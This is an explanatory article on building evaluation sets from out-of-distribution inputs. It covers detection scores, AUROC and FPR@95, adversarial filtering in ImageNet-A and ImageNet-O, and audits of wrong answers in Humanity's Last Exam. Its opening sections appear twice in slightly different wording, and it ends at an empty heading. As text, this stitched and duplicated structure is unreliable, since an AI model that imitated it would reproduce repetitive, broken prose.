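# Building diverse evaluation sets for AI models with out-of-distribution detection and human curation

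## How a test set is built from unfamiliar inputs

A test set is a collection of inputs with known correct answers on which developers measure a trained machine-learning model. Most test sets come from the same source as the training data, because developers gather one large collection, train the model on a random part of it and keep the rest for testing. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). These labels depend on the training set, so a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier trained on animals but ID for one trained on vehicles. Developers use OOD test sets to see how a model behaves on material unlike its training data. They can write the inputs by hand or search for them in a large collection. To search, they score every item by how different it looks from the training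 data, take a varied selection of the high-scoring items, and have people check the result.

### Fit to a source and mastery of a task

If the training data are a sample from some distribution P, a random held-out portion is a second sample from P, and the model's accuracy on it estimates the chance of a correct answer on the next item from P. A larger test set only makes that estimate more precise. The data also contain patterns from their source, such as a particular camera, hospital, or group of writers. If one of those patterns happens to predict the answer, a model can rely on it instead of learning the task and still score well on the held-out portion, because both portions contain it. A random split can therefore expose a model that has memorised its training items, but not one that relies on these patterns.

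The LessWrong post *the true test dataset for a generalised task* gives an example in which a model must describe how a program would run, given its code. If every program in the training and test sets is in Python, a model could score well even if it can handle only a narrow family of Python programs. The post therefore suggests a test set entirely in Java. A model that learned from Python alone and still describes Java programs correctly has probably learned something about how programs run. According to the post, a test set that differs this much from the training data measures overfitting to the distribution behind the sample, while an ordinary test set guards against overfitting to the sample itself.

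Test items should be as far from the training data as possible while still belonging to the task. A poem is further from Python than a Java program is, but a poem can't be run, so a model's failure to predict what it would do is uninformative. The post leaves it to the developer to decide what belongs to the task. A developer who wants a tool only for Python just has to look for distant items within Python, such as programs in another style that do very different things. Success on unfamiliar items is easier to interpret than failure. A model that succeeds on Java probably has some general skill, whereas one that fails may lack the skill or may just not know Java's notation.

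Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran something close to this test in *CRUXEval-X*. They translated short Python functions into eighteen other languages, checked the translations by running them, and had models work out a function's input from its output or the reverse, on 500 problems per language. Two small models, phi-1 and phi-1.5, had trained on Python alone. When the task was to find an input, phi-1.5 solved 25.8% of the problems in Python and 26.8% in Java, while phi-1 solved 11.8% and 2.8%. By the forum post's reasoning, phi-1.5 passes, at a low level, and phi-1 fails. I would not rely too heavily on this result, since phi-1 also solved 23.6% in Perl, twice its Python score, so something besides an understanding of programs must affect the scores.

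## How a test set is built from unfamiliar inputs

A test set is a collection of inputs with known correct answers on which developers measure a trained machine-learning model. Most test sets come from the same source as the training data. Developers gather one large collection, train the model on a random part of it and keep the rest for testing. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). These labels depend on the training set, so a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier trained on animals but ID for one trained on vehicles. Developers use OOD test sets to see how a model behaves on material unlike its training data. They can write the inputs by hand or search for them in a large collection. To search, they score every item by how different it looks from the training data,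 take a varied selection from the highest-scoring items, and have people check the result.

### Fit to a source and mastery of a task

If the training data and a randomly held-out test set are both samples from a distribution P, the model's accuracy on the test set estimates its chance of answering the next item from P correctly. A larger test set makes this estimate more precise but gives no information about accuracy on other distributions. P includes all the characteristics of the data's source, such as the camera, the hospital, or the conventions of the people who wrote the text. If one of these happens to predict the answer, a model can rely on it instead of learning the task and still score well on both the training and test data. A random split therefore exposes a model that has memorised its training items, but not one that relies on characteristics of the source.

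A post on the forum LessWrong, *the true test dataset for a generalised task*, gives the example of a model that must describe how a program would run, given its code. If every program in the training and test sets is in Python, a model that can handle only a narrow family of Python programs could still score highly. The post therefore suggests a test set entirely in Java. A model trained only on Python that still describes Java programs correctly has probably learned something about how programs run. According to the post, such a test set measures overfitting to the distribution behind the sample, whereas an ordinary test set guards against overfitting to the sample itself.

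Test items should lie as far from the training data as possible while still belonging to the task. A poem is further from Python than a Java program is, but a poem can't be executed, so a model's failure to predict its execution is uninformative. The post leaves it to the developer to decide what belongs to the task. A developer who wants a tool for Python only needs to look within Python, for programs written in another style that do very different things. Success on the resulting test is more informative than failure. Success on Java is hard to explain without some general skill, whereas a model may fail because it lacks the skill or only because it doesn't know Java's notation.

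Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran something close to this test in *CRUXEval-X*. They translated short Python functions into eighteen other languages, checked the translations by running them, and had models work out a function's input from its output or the reverse, on 500 problems per language. Two small models, phi-1 and phi-1.5, had trained only on Python. When asked to find an input, phi-1.5 solved 25.8% of the problems in Python and 26.8% in Java, while phi-1 solved 11.8% and 2.8%. By the forum post's reasoning, phi-1.5 passes, at a low level, and phi-1 fails. The evidence is shaky, though, because phi-1 also solved 23.6% in Perl, twice its Python score. Something besides an understanding of programs must affect these scores. The Java functions are also translations of the Python ones, so they differ in notation but not in what they do. GPT-4o scored 70.6% in Python and 69.8% in Java,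 but it has almost certainly trained on both, so its scores don't show how it handles an unfamiliar language.

### The procedure in six steps

Finding items that are distant and still belong to the task takes six steps. Each requires a decision that no formula can supply.

1. Name the reference data. These are the training data, or a stand-in for them, against which the developer measures unfamiliarity, and the developer has to choose the collection. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection in images, define OOD only relative to a reference distribution: a second distribution qualifies when nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the reference distribution has almost none. Real sources seldom separate so cleanly. With large language models, outsiders often cannot inspect the training data and have to settle for a stand-in.

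2. Gather a candidate pool, the large collection from which the test items will come. The choice is where to look, and it limits everything after it, since no score can find a Java program in a pool of Python. The pool must also be much larger than the intended test set. In *TestPrism* (2026), a benchmark for the writing of software tests, one filter left 12,937 tasks and a later one 6,731. The final test set holds 300.

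3. Score the pool. An OOD score is a number for each input, higher when the input looks less like the reference data; a score together with a threshold is a detector. The developer picks the score and the threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes one way to set the threshold from the reference data alone: choose a tolerable error rate α, sort the scores of the n reference items, and cut at position n(1 − α). With 1,000 items and α = 0.05, the cut falls at the 950th score. Sometimes a known attribute can replace the score altogether. The forum post cites WILDS, a suite of tasks with ready-made OOD splits, for tumour images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera traps.

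4. Spread the selection over kinds of input. The highest scores in a pool may all belong to near-copies of one odd item, so the developer must decide which kinds the set should cover and in what proportions. For *TestPrism* the rule was a quota for each source, in proportion to its size, with random sampling inside each source. Automatic methods exist too, and *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compares fifteen of them.

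5. Have people review what is left. Human curation means checking that each item is valid, correctly labelled and truly outside the training classes or topics. Someone has to settle how many reviewers see each item and what they may do with a doubtful one. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a curated collection of tasks for AI agents, fourteen reviewers could accept a task, flag it for repair, reject it or pass it up. One senior reviewer sufficed for a task; junior reviewers worked at least in pairs. More than 110 tasks survived, a panel of three senior reviewers chose 100, and at least two senior reviewers then examined each of those again alongside records of what models had done on it. The process yielded no single figure for how often reviewers agreed, which makes its reliability hard to judge from outside. In *TestPrism*, automatic checks and human review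 together removed 165 of 773 candidates, or 21.3%.

6. Lock the set away. A held-out set stays out of training and out of every choice made while developing the model, so the developer must decide who may run models on it and how often. The forum post treats a distant test set as close to single-use, because repeated tuning against it turns it into one more validation set, and recommends several in reserve. Zhang and colleagues tune detectors on separate OOD images whose classes do not occur in the test images; earlier researchers had often tuned on the test images themselves.

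*TestPrism* and *Harbor-Index* illustrate the later steps only. Neither team describes choosing tasks for their distance from a model's training data.

### Kinds of shift

A distant test set can measure different things depending on how its items differ from the reference data. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or read while the correct labels stay within the known set, as when a classifier that learned dogs from sharp photographs receives a blurry photograph of a dog. Semantic shift occurs when inputs have classes or meanings absent from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that receives an airplane. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe covariate shift as a change in the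 distribution of inputs, p(x), but not in the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), and semantic shift as a change in both.

The classifier has a correct label for the blurry dog but not for the airplane. A test set with covariate shift can therefore show whether the model still performs the task, which is the intended use of Java in the forum post. A test set with semantic shift can show only whether the model, or a detector attached to it, identifies inputs that the model should not answer. Terminology varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues reserve "OOD" for semantic shift and count the blurry dog as in-distribution. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for text, separating unknown categories from changes of domain or style.

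OOD inputs are also classed as near, if they closely resemble the training data, or far, if they hardly resemble it. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues treat CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other objects, as near and the handwritten digits of MNIST as far. Mukhoti and colleagues object that no existing measure of nearness is independent of the model. The objection applies to ImageNet, whose thousand classes make similarity of meaning hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues sorted collections into near and far for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them, so those detectors do worse on the near group by construction.

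### Four basic scores

Three of the four basic scores use a neural network trained on the reference data. For an input x, the network computes a feature vector f(x), the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer, and converts it into a probability for each known class using softmax. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar input, though several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

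Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the probability of the top class as a simple signal. Turned into an OOD score, it is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \, p(y = k \mid x)$$

The score measures how uncertain the classifier is among the labels it was trained on. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03.

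Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, work with the feature vector itself. They compute the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix, which records how widely training items scatter around their class means:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

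The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input is from the closest class mean, relative to how much the training data varies in that direction. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1, an input that differs from the mean by 2 on only the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while one that differs by 2 on only the second scores 2²/1 = 4.

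This distance suits features that form one bell-shaped cloud per class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of their network and found that they do not. Their own score drops the assumption. They scale every feature vector to length one, giving z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and measure the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

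$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The distance from an input to its k-th nearest training example, measured in the model's feature space, shows how far the input is from familiar data. "Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10, so a single stray training image nearby does not make an input look familiar.

For text, a language model that has learned from the reference data assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The negative log-likelihood of a text of T tokens adds these up, and perplexity averages them first:

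$$\text{NLL}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{NLL}(x)}{T}\right)$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable a whole text is, while perplexity measures how improbable it is per token. If every token has probability 0.1, a five-token text has an NLL of 11.5 and a twenty-token text has one of 46.1, but both have a perplexity of 10. Ranking by NLL therefore favours long texts. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives this as the reason for using perplexity.

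### AUROC and FPR@95

Two figures summarise how well a score separates OOD from ID inputs. Take ten inputs, five of each kind, in order of their scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Five OOD inputs and five ID inputs make 25 pairs. The OOD inputs at 8, 9 and 10 score higher than all five ID inputs, and those at 5 and 6 score higher than four each. So 23 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

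FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. With only five ID inputs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at a score of 7. It then also accepts the OOD inputs at 5 and 6, so FPR@95 is 2/5, or 40%. FPR@95 depends heavily on the highest-scoring ID inputs. If the ID input at 7 scored 11 instead, AUROC would fall only to 0.80, but FPR@95 would rise to 100%.

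Papers differ in which class they treat as positive when they compute FPR@95. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their figure is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the same scores on the toy set, that would be 1/5, or 20%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Neither figure measures what share of the items a detector flags are really OOD. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are OOD and the detector has the 40% FPR@95 from the toy set. It flags 60 of the 100 OOD items and 5% of the 9,900 ID items, which is 495. Only about one in nine flagged items is OOD, which is a major reason for human review.

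On real images, the ranking of the scores changes with the OOD data. Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured FPR@95 against five other image collections. The average was 57.7% for the softmax score, 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour distance. But the Mahalanobis distance had a lower rate than the nearest-neighbour distance on photographs of house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and a higher one on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). A developer with an open pool does not know in advance which case applies. The nearest-neighbour score also did worse on OOD data closer to the training data. With a network trained to pull images of the same class together, its rate averaged 11.1% on the same five collections but was 38.8% on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 more closely.

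### Unfamiliar, difficult, rare and invalid

A developer may wrongly take a high score as a sign that an item is hard, or a model's mistake as a sign that it is unfamiliar. The table gives examples for a classifier trained on a film website's reviews to tell favourable ones from unfavourable ones. Each item has only one of the four properties.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Comes from a different source than the reference data | A plainly favourable restaurant review |
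| Difficult | Has a correct answer that the model tends to miss | A film review with five sentences of praise for the actors and a last line that condemns the film |
| Rare | Comes from the same source, but from a thinly populated part of it | A plainly favourable review of a silent film |
| Invalid | Has no correct answer, or the recorded answer is wrong | An ordinary favourable film review that an annotator marked as unfavourable |

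*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports a case similar to the restaurant review. A classifier trained on film reviews scored 93.8% on reviews from its own source and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses, although perplexity distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 0.987. In another experiment, accuracy did fall on the more distant data. A model trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, scored 90.1% on SNLI but 67.5% on RTE, a collection for the same task from another domain. A model trained on RTE, however, scored 75.1% on RTE and 82.0% on SNLI. Accuracy on a distant set thus depends on how difficult its items are as well as on how far they are from the training data.

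The basic scores mix these properties in different ways. A review that praises the actors but condemns the film may leave the classifier undecided, which raises the review's softmax score even though the review comes from the training source. Li and colleagues say this confuses uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about the input's origin, and they doubt that classifier-based scores can avoid the problem. Nearest-neighbour distance and perplexity are more likely to flag the silent-film review, which also comes from the training source but has few neighbours in the training data.

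The mislabelled review does not stand out on any of the four scores, because none of them uses the recorded label and the review's text is ordinary. Selection by model error, known as adversarial filtering, does pick it out, but only because the wrong label makes a correct judgement look like an error. Suppose annotators have mislabelled 20 of 1,000 reviews and the classifier judges 95% of all reviews correctly. It misjudges 49 of the 980 correctly labelled reviews, and its correct judgements on 19 of the mislabelled ones also count as errors. A developer who keeps only the apparent errors ends up with 68 reviews, of which 28% are mislabelled, compared with 2% in the original pool.

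## ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and Humanity's Last Exam: items chosen because models get them wrong

Adversarial filtering keeps only the items that a model gets wrong, and it requires neither the training data nor an OOD score. As in the film-review example, it keeps items whose recorded answers are wrong along with the hard ones. How much this matters depends on the people who check the remaining items. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used the method to build two sets of photographs, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test for language models, later applied a similar filter to its questions.

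### From web photographs to ImageNet-A

Photographs in ImageNet's test set tend to be simple, clear close-ups. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a classifier can label many of them using cues that have little to do with the object, such as the green pasture behind a cow. Deleting every photograph that a classifier labels correctly also deletes the ones it gets right by using such cues.

To build ImageNet-A, researchers first chose 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes so that confusing any two would be a serious error, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, and not a small one, like mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes whose appearance has changed since 2012, such as "iPod". They then downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, where users post and label wildlife pictures, from the photo site Flickr,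 and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. They used the users' labels and tags as provisional answers. ImageNet's own test set would have been too small, because the filter would have left some classes with no photographs.

For the filter they used two copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Both had trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. One then trained further on the 200, while for the other the researchers read off only the outputs for those 200. Each copy labelled ten crops of every photograph. A photograph x with correct class y stayed in the pool only if it met two conditions for both copies, m = 1 and m = 2:

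$$\hat y_m(c) \neq y \ \text{ for every crop } c \text{ of } x, \qquad p_m(y \mid x) \le 0.15$$

Here ŷ is the label that a copy of the classifier gives to a crop. The second condition removes photographs that a copy came close to labeling correctly. Suppose one copy gives a photograph of a Persian cat a probability of 60% for lynx and 20% for Persian cat. The copy's label is wrong, but the condition still removes the photograph because 20% is too high a probability for the correct label.

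Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, then made up far too much of what was left. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted many kinds of error in the set, so they included each confusion at most 15 times. Graduate students made the final selection by hand, checking that every photograph was clear and valid and showed only one of the classes. The last check was difficult because a large share of photographs contain several classes, so the students memorised the classes. The same problem turned up later in other OOD image sets. The work on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O took several months, and ImageNet-A ended up with 7,500 photographs.

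The dragonfly class shows how much each step removed:

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| Filter with two ResNet-50 classifiers | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Cap of 15 per confusion | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one in a thousand downloaded images reached the final set. The 1,372 photographs left out at the last step weren't necessarily bad, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that hundreds more could have qualified if the students had had time.

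If the cap applied to each wrong label separately, the 1,452 photographs must involve at least 97 different wrong labels, since 96 would allow only 1,440. The pictures themselves could still be very similar. In frames of an alligator swimming, the researchers saw the classifier's answer jump between unrelated classes, including cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. Up to 45 near-identical frames could therefore pass the cap as three different confusions. The cap would also reduce a hundred very different photographs of dragonflies to 15 if the classifier mistook them all for the same other insect. It limits how often one mistake appears, but detecting repeated pictures requires a person or a separate measure of similarity.

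### How far ImageNet-A is from ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs by error, so they needed separate evidence that the set differs from the training data. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images through the features that a neural network computes for them. Each collection is summarised by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its features:

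$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The FID between two sets is zero when their means and covariances are identical. It is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, which come from the same source, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them.

This is good evidence that the two sources differ as collections, but weaker evidence about any single photograph, because a few very odd images can shift the mean as much as many slightly odd ones. The figure also combines the effect of the filter with that of the websites, since photographs from iNaturalist and Flickr might differ from ImageNet even without a filter. Separating the two effects would require an FID for the unfiltered downloads.

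The images also have to be valid examples of the classification task. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Those students had memorised the classes, and students had picked the photographs for clarity, so an outsider would probably do somewhat worse. Even so, the estimate shows that most of the recorded labels are correct.

Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on regular ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, but DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scores 2.16% on ImageNet-A. Random guessing would score 0.5%. The table gives the results for several models on both sets. The ImageNet-O column uses a measure explained below, for which chance level is 16.67%.

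| Model | ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O, AUPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77 | 15.44 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16 | 16.11 |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17 | 16.20 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05 | 18.00 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 | 23.90 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 | 24.8 |

DenseNet-121's score of 2% measures its performance on the photographs that an earlier classifier found hardest, not on photographs from the web in general. The filter had already removed 89% of the dragonflies because a ResNet-50 recognised them at least in part, and DenseNet-121 would presumably have recognised many of those too. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the co-authors, similarly describes the two sets as a way for researchers to concentrate on the blind spots that remain in ImageNet.

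Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to raise the score. Training on altered photographs helped little. CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another, brought a ResNet-50 from 2.17% to 7.3%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, raised the score to 11.41%. Changing the architecture helped more. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, has the highest score in the paper at 28.2%, but it dates from late 2020, so its result doesn't show how hard the set is for the image models of 2025 and 2026.

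### ImageNet-O and the outsiders that look familiar

The photographs in ImageNet-A belong to known classes, so the set has covariate shift. ImageNet-O has semantic shift, and its images were chosen in the opposite way. The researchers took ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection gathered the same way as ImageNet, and removed everything that belongs to ImageNet's thousand classes. They then ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. None of its labels could be correct, so a good detector should have shown low confidence. The researchers kept the photographs that it labelled with high confidence and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops class.

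ImageNet-O consists of photographs that the classifier assigns to a wrong class with high confidence. The out-of-distribution (OOD) detector was the softmax score, so a photograph misclassified with 99% confidence has an OOD score of 0.01 and ranks near the bottom for unfamiliarity.

A developer who scores a pool with this detector and keeps only the high-scoring items would therefore discard all of ImageNet-O and keep the out-of-distribution items that the detector already catches. The same detector, or one like it, would then appear to perform very well on that set because the selection had removed the items the detector misses, which are the most useful ones for testing detectors.

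Missed outsiders are much easier to find in a labelled pool. Hendrycks and colleagues already knew from ImageNet-22K's class labels which photographs were outsiders, so they used low scores only to find the difficult ones. With an unlabelled pool, a developer has to search everything the detector accepts. In the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, the detector accepts 40 OOD items and 9,405 ID items, so a reviewer would have to look at about 236 accepted items to find one outsider. Reviewing a random sample of the low-scoring items is still worthwhile because it gives an estimate of how many outsiders the detector misses.

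Hendrycks and colleagues measure detectors on ImageNet-O by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the area averages precision over all levels of recall. A random detector's precision equals the share of OOD inputs in the test. The test combines 2,000 OOD images with 10,000 ordinary validation photographs, 50 from each of 200 classes, so a random detector would score 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%. Many of the classifiers in the paper score close to this level, and several score slightly below it. Other detectors based on the classifier did no better. For example, replacing the top probability with the largest raw output before softmax lowered DenseNet-121's result from 16.1% to 15.8%.

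Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for models that train on ImageNet-22K, because all 2,000 photographs come from that collection and so are no longer OOD. Their own result with a similar collection shows a smaller effect than they warn of. A ResNet-50 that trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet's thousand classes reached only 21.86%, though the second round of training may have erased much of what the network had learned about the extra classes. The warning still matters today, since many image models train on large web collections that could contain the photographs or others like them.

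### The same filter for expert questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to language models. The test has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes and the chance of co-authorship. The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026).

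Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. An exact-answer question passed if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

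Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could change a question and try again, unlike the makers of ImageNet-A. Phan and colleagues encouraged them to revise a question, for instance by adding answer choices, when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Some questions are therefore difficult because contributors edited them to make these particular models fail.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the remaining questions from 0 to 5 and sent comments to the contributors. Each question received one to three reviews. In a second round, the organisers and the better reviewers approved the final questions. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a review from April 2025, gives the size of the set as 3,000. After the first release, the organisers paid members of the public to report errors, had students solve a sample in full, and removed questions that a simple web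 search could answer. They also keep a private held-out set to check whether developers have fitted their models to the public questions.

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were told that a review would take three to five minutes on average, and that they did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five. This limit on checking is the largest difference from ImageNet-A, where a student who has memorised the 200 classes can tell at a glance whether a photograph shows a dragonfly. Checking a graduate-level calculation, or a claim that only a few specialists know, can take hours.

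None of the steps measures how far a question is from the models' training data. The rule against searchable questions excludes the most obvious cases of material available online, but an original question can still use familiar methods. Although HLE is built to be difficult, it is unknown whether its questions are OOD for any particular model.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The filter for HLE also lets through questions whose recorded answers are wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong recorded answer and nearly all of those passed, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%. The reviewers would then have to find them while spending a few minutes on each question.

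FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam with its own literature-search agent and human experts. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. Whether the other 20% were correct depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule for selecting questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also points to short reviews as a cause, and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted version.

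Phan and colleagues arrived at lower figures. They had experts examine 200 questions, removed or revised others with similar faults, and then had experts examine 200 more. In the end, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. A separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%. Counting a question as disputed when only one expert dissented would have raised that 18% to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's result. Phan and colleagues prefer to use several reviewers and get a reply from the question's author, because sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter.

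That defence is fair for some questions, but less convincing for those that draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which Phan and colleagues included on purpose. Outsiders can rarely verify these questions, so the audit is unlikely to reveal a contributor's mistake.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and the team's own experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and listed 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up 73% of the exam, but this is not an error rate. Some repairs affected only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, and many of the uncertain questions come from subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the team could not determine whether the answer was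 correct.

Their model scores allow a better estimate. The table gives accuracy on text-only questions for the whole exam, then for the questions whose wording or answer the team changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original (%) | Whole exam, corrected (%) | Changed questions, original (%) | Changed questions, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
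| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

If the whole gain comes from the changed questions, their share of the exam is the gain on the whole exam divided by the gain on those questions. For GPT-5.2 that is 9.95/38.04, or 26%. The share is also 26% for Gemini, Claude and Grok, and 29% for DeepSeek. So the team changed the wording or the answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. The share with wrong answers must be lower, because many of the wording changes only repaired notation.

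The corrected questions are also easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 gets 43.1% of them right but only 29.0% of the whole corrected exam, and GPT-5.2 gets 52.5% against 43.3%. One would expect this if many of them were never hard and passed the filter only because of a faulty answer or wording. Alternatively, because the team used models to find suspicious answers, some corrections may have moved the official answer towards the answers models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk, but only a check without models could rule it out. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models in the comparison. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the whole exam, about as much as its competitors, so there is no sign of favouritism.

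The errors affected HLE's calibration scores as well as accuracy. These scores compare a model's stated confidence with its share of correct answers. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The model had seemed overconfident partly because some of its correct answers had been marked wrong.

### Scores from 2025 to early 2026

Phan and colleagues reported very low initial scores: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.0% for o1. o3-mini scored highest, with 13.4% on the text-only questions. The models used to filter the questions scored above zero because their answers vary between runs and some multiple-choice guesses succeed. Phan and colleagues kept the questions these models sometimes got right and cautioned against reading much into small changes near zero.

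Scores then rose quickly. *ReThinker* (2026) reports about 25.4% for Grok-4, a model from mid-2025. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) puts the leading model on the public leaderboard at about 38%, close to the 40.4% that Zhai and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Pro. Phan and colleagues had thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was somewhat early judging by these figures. The three papers reporting these scores date from February 2026, and developers have released several generations of models since, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

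Errors in the official answers matter more as scores rise. The 15% of official answers that are disputed hardly affect a score of 3%, but they largely determine a score near the top. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that solved every question correctly would score about 85%, and a higher score would be a reason to suspect that it had learned the official answers.

### Whether filtering is unfair to the filter model

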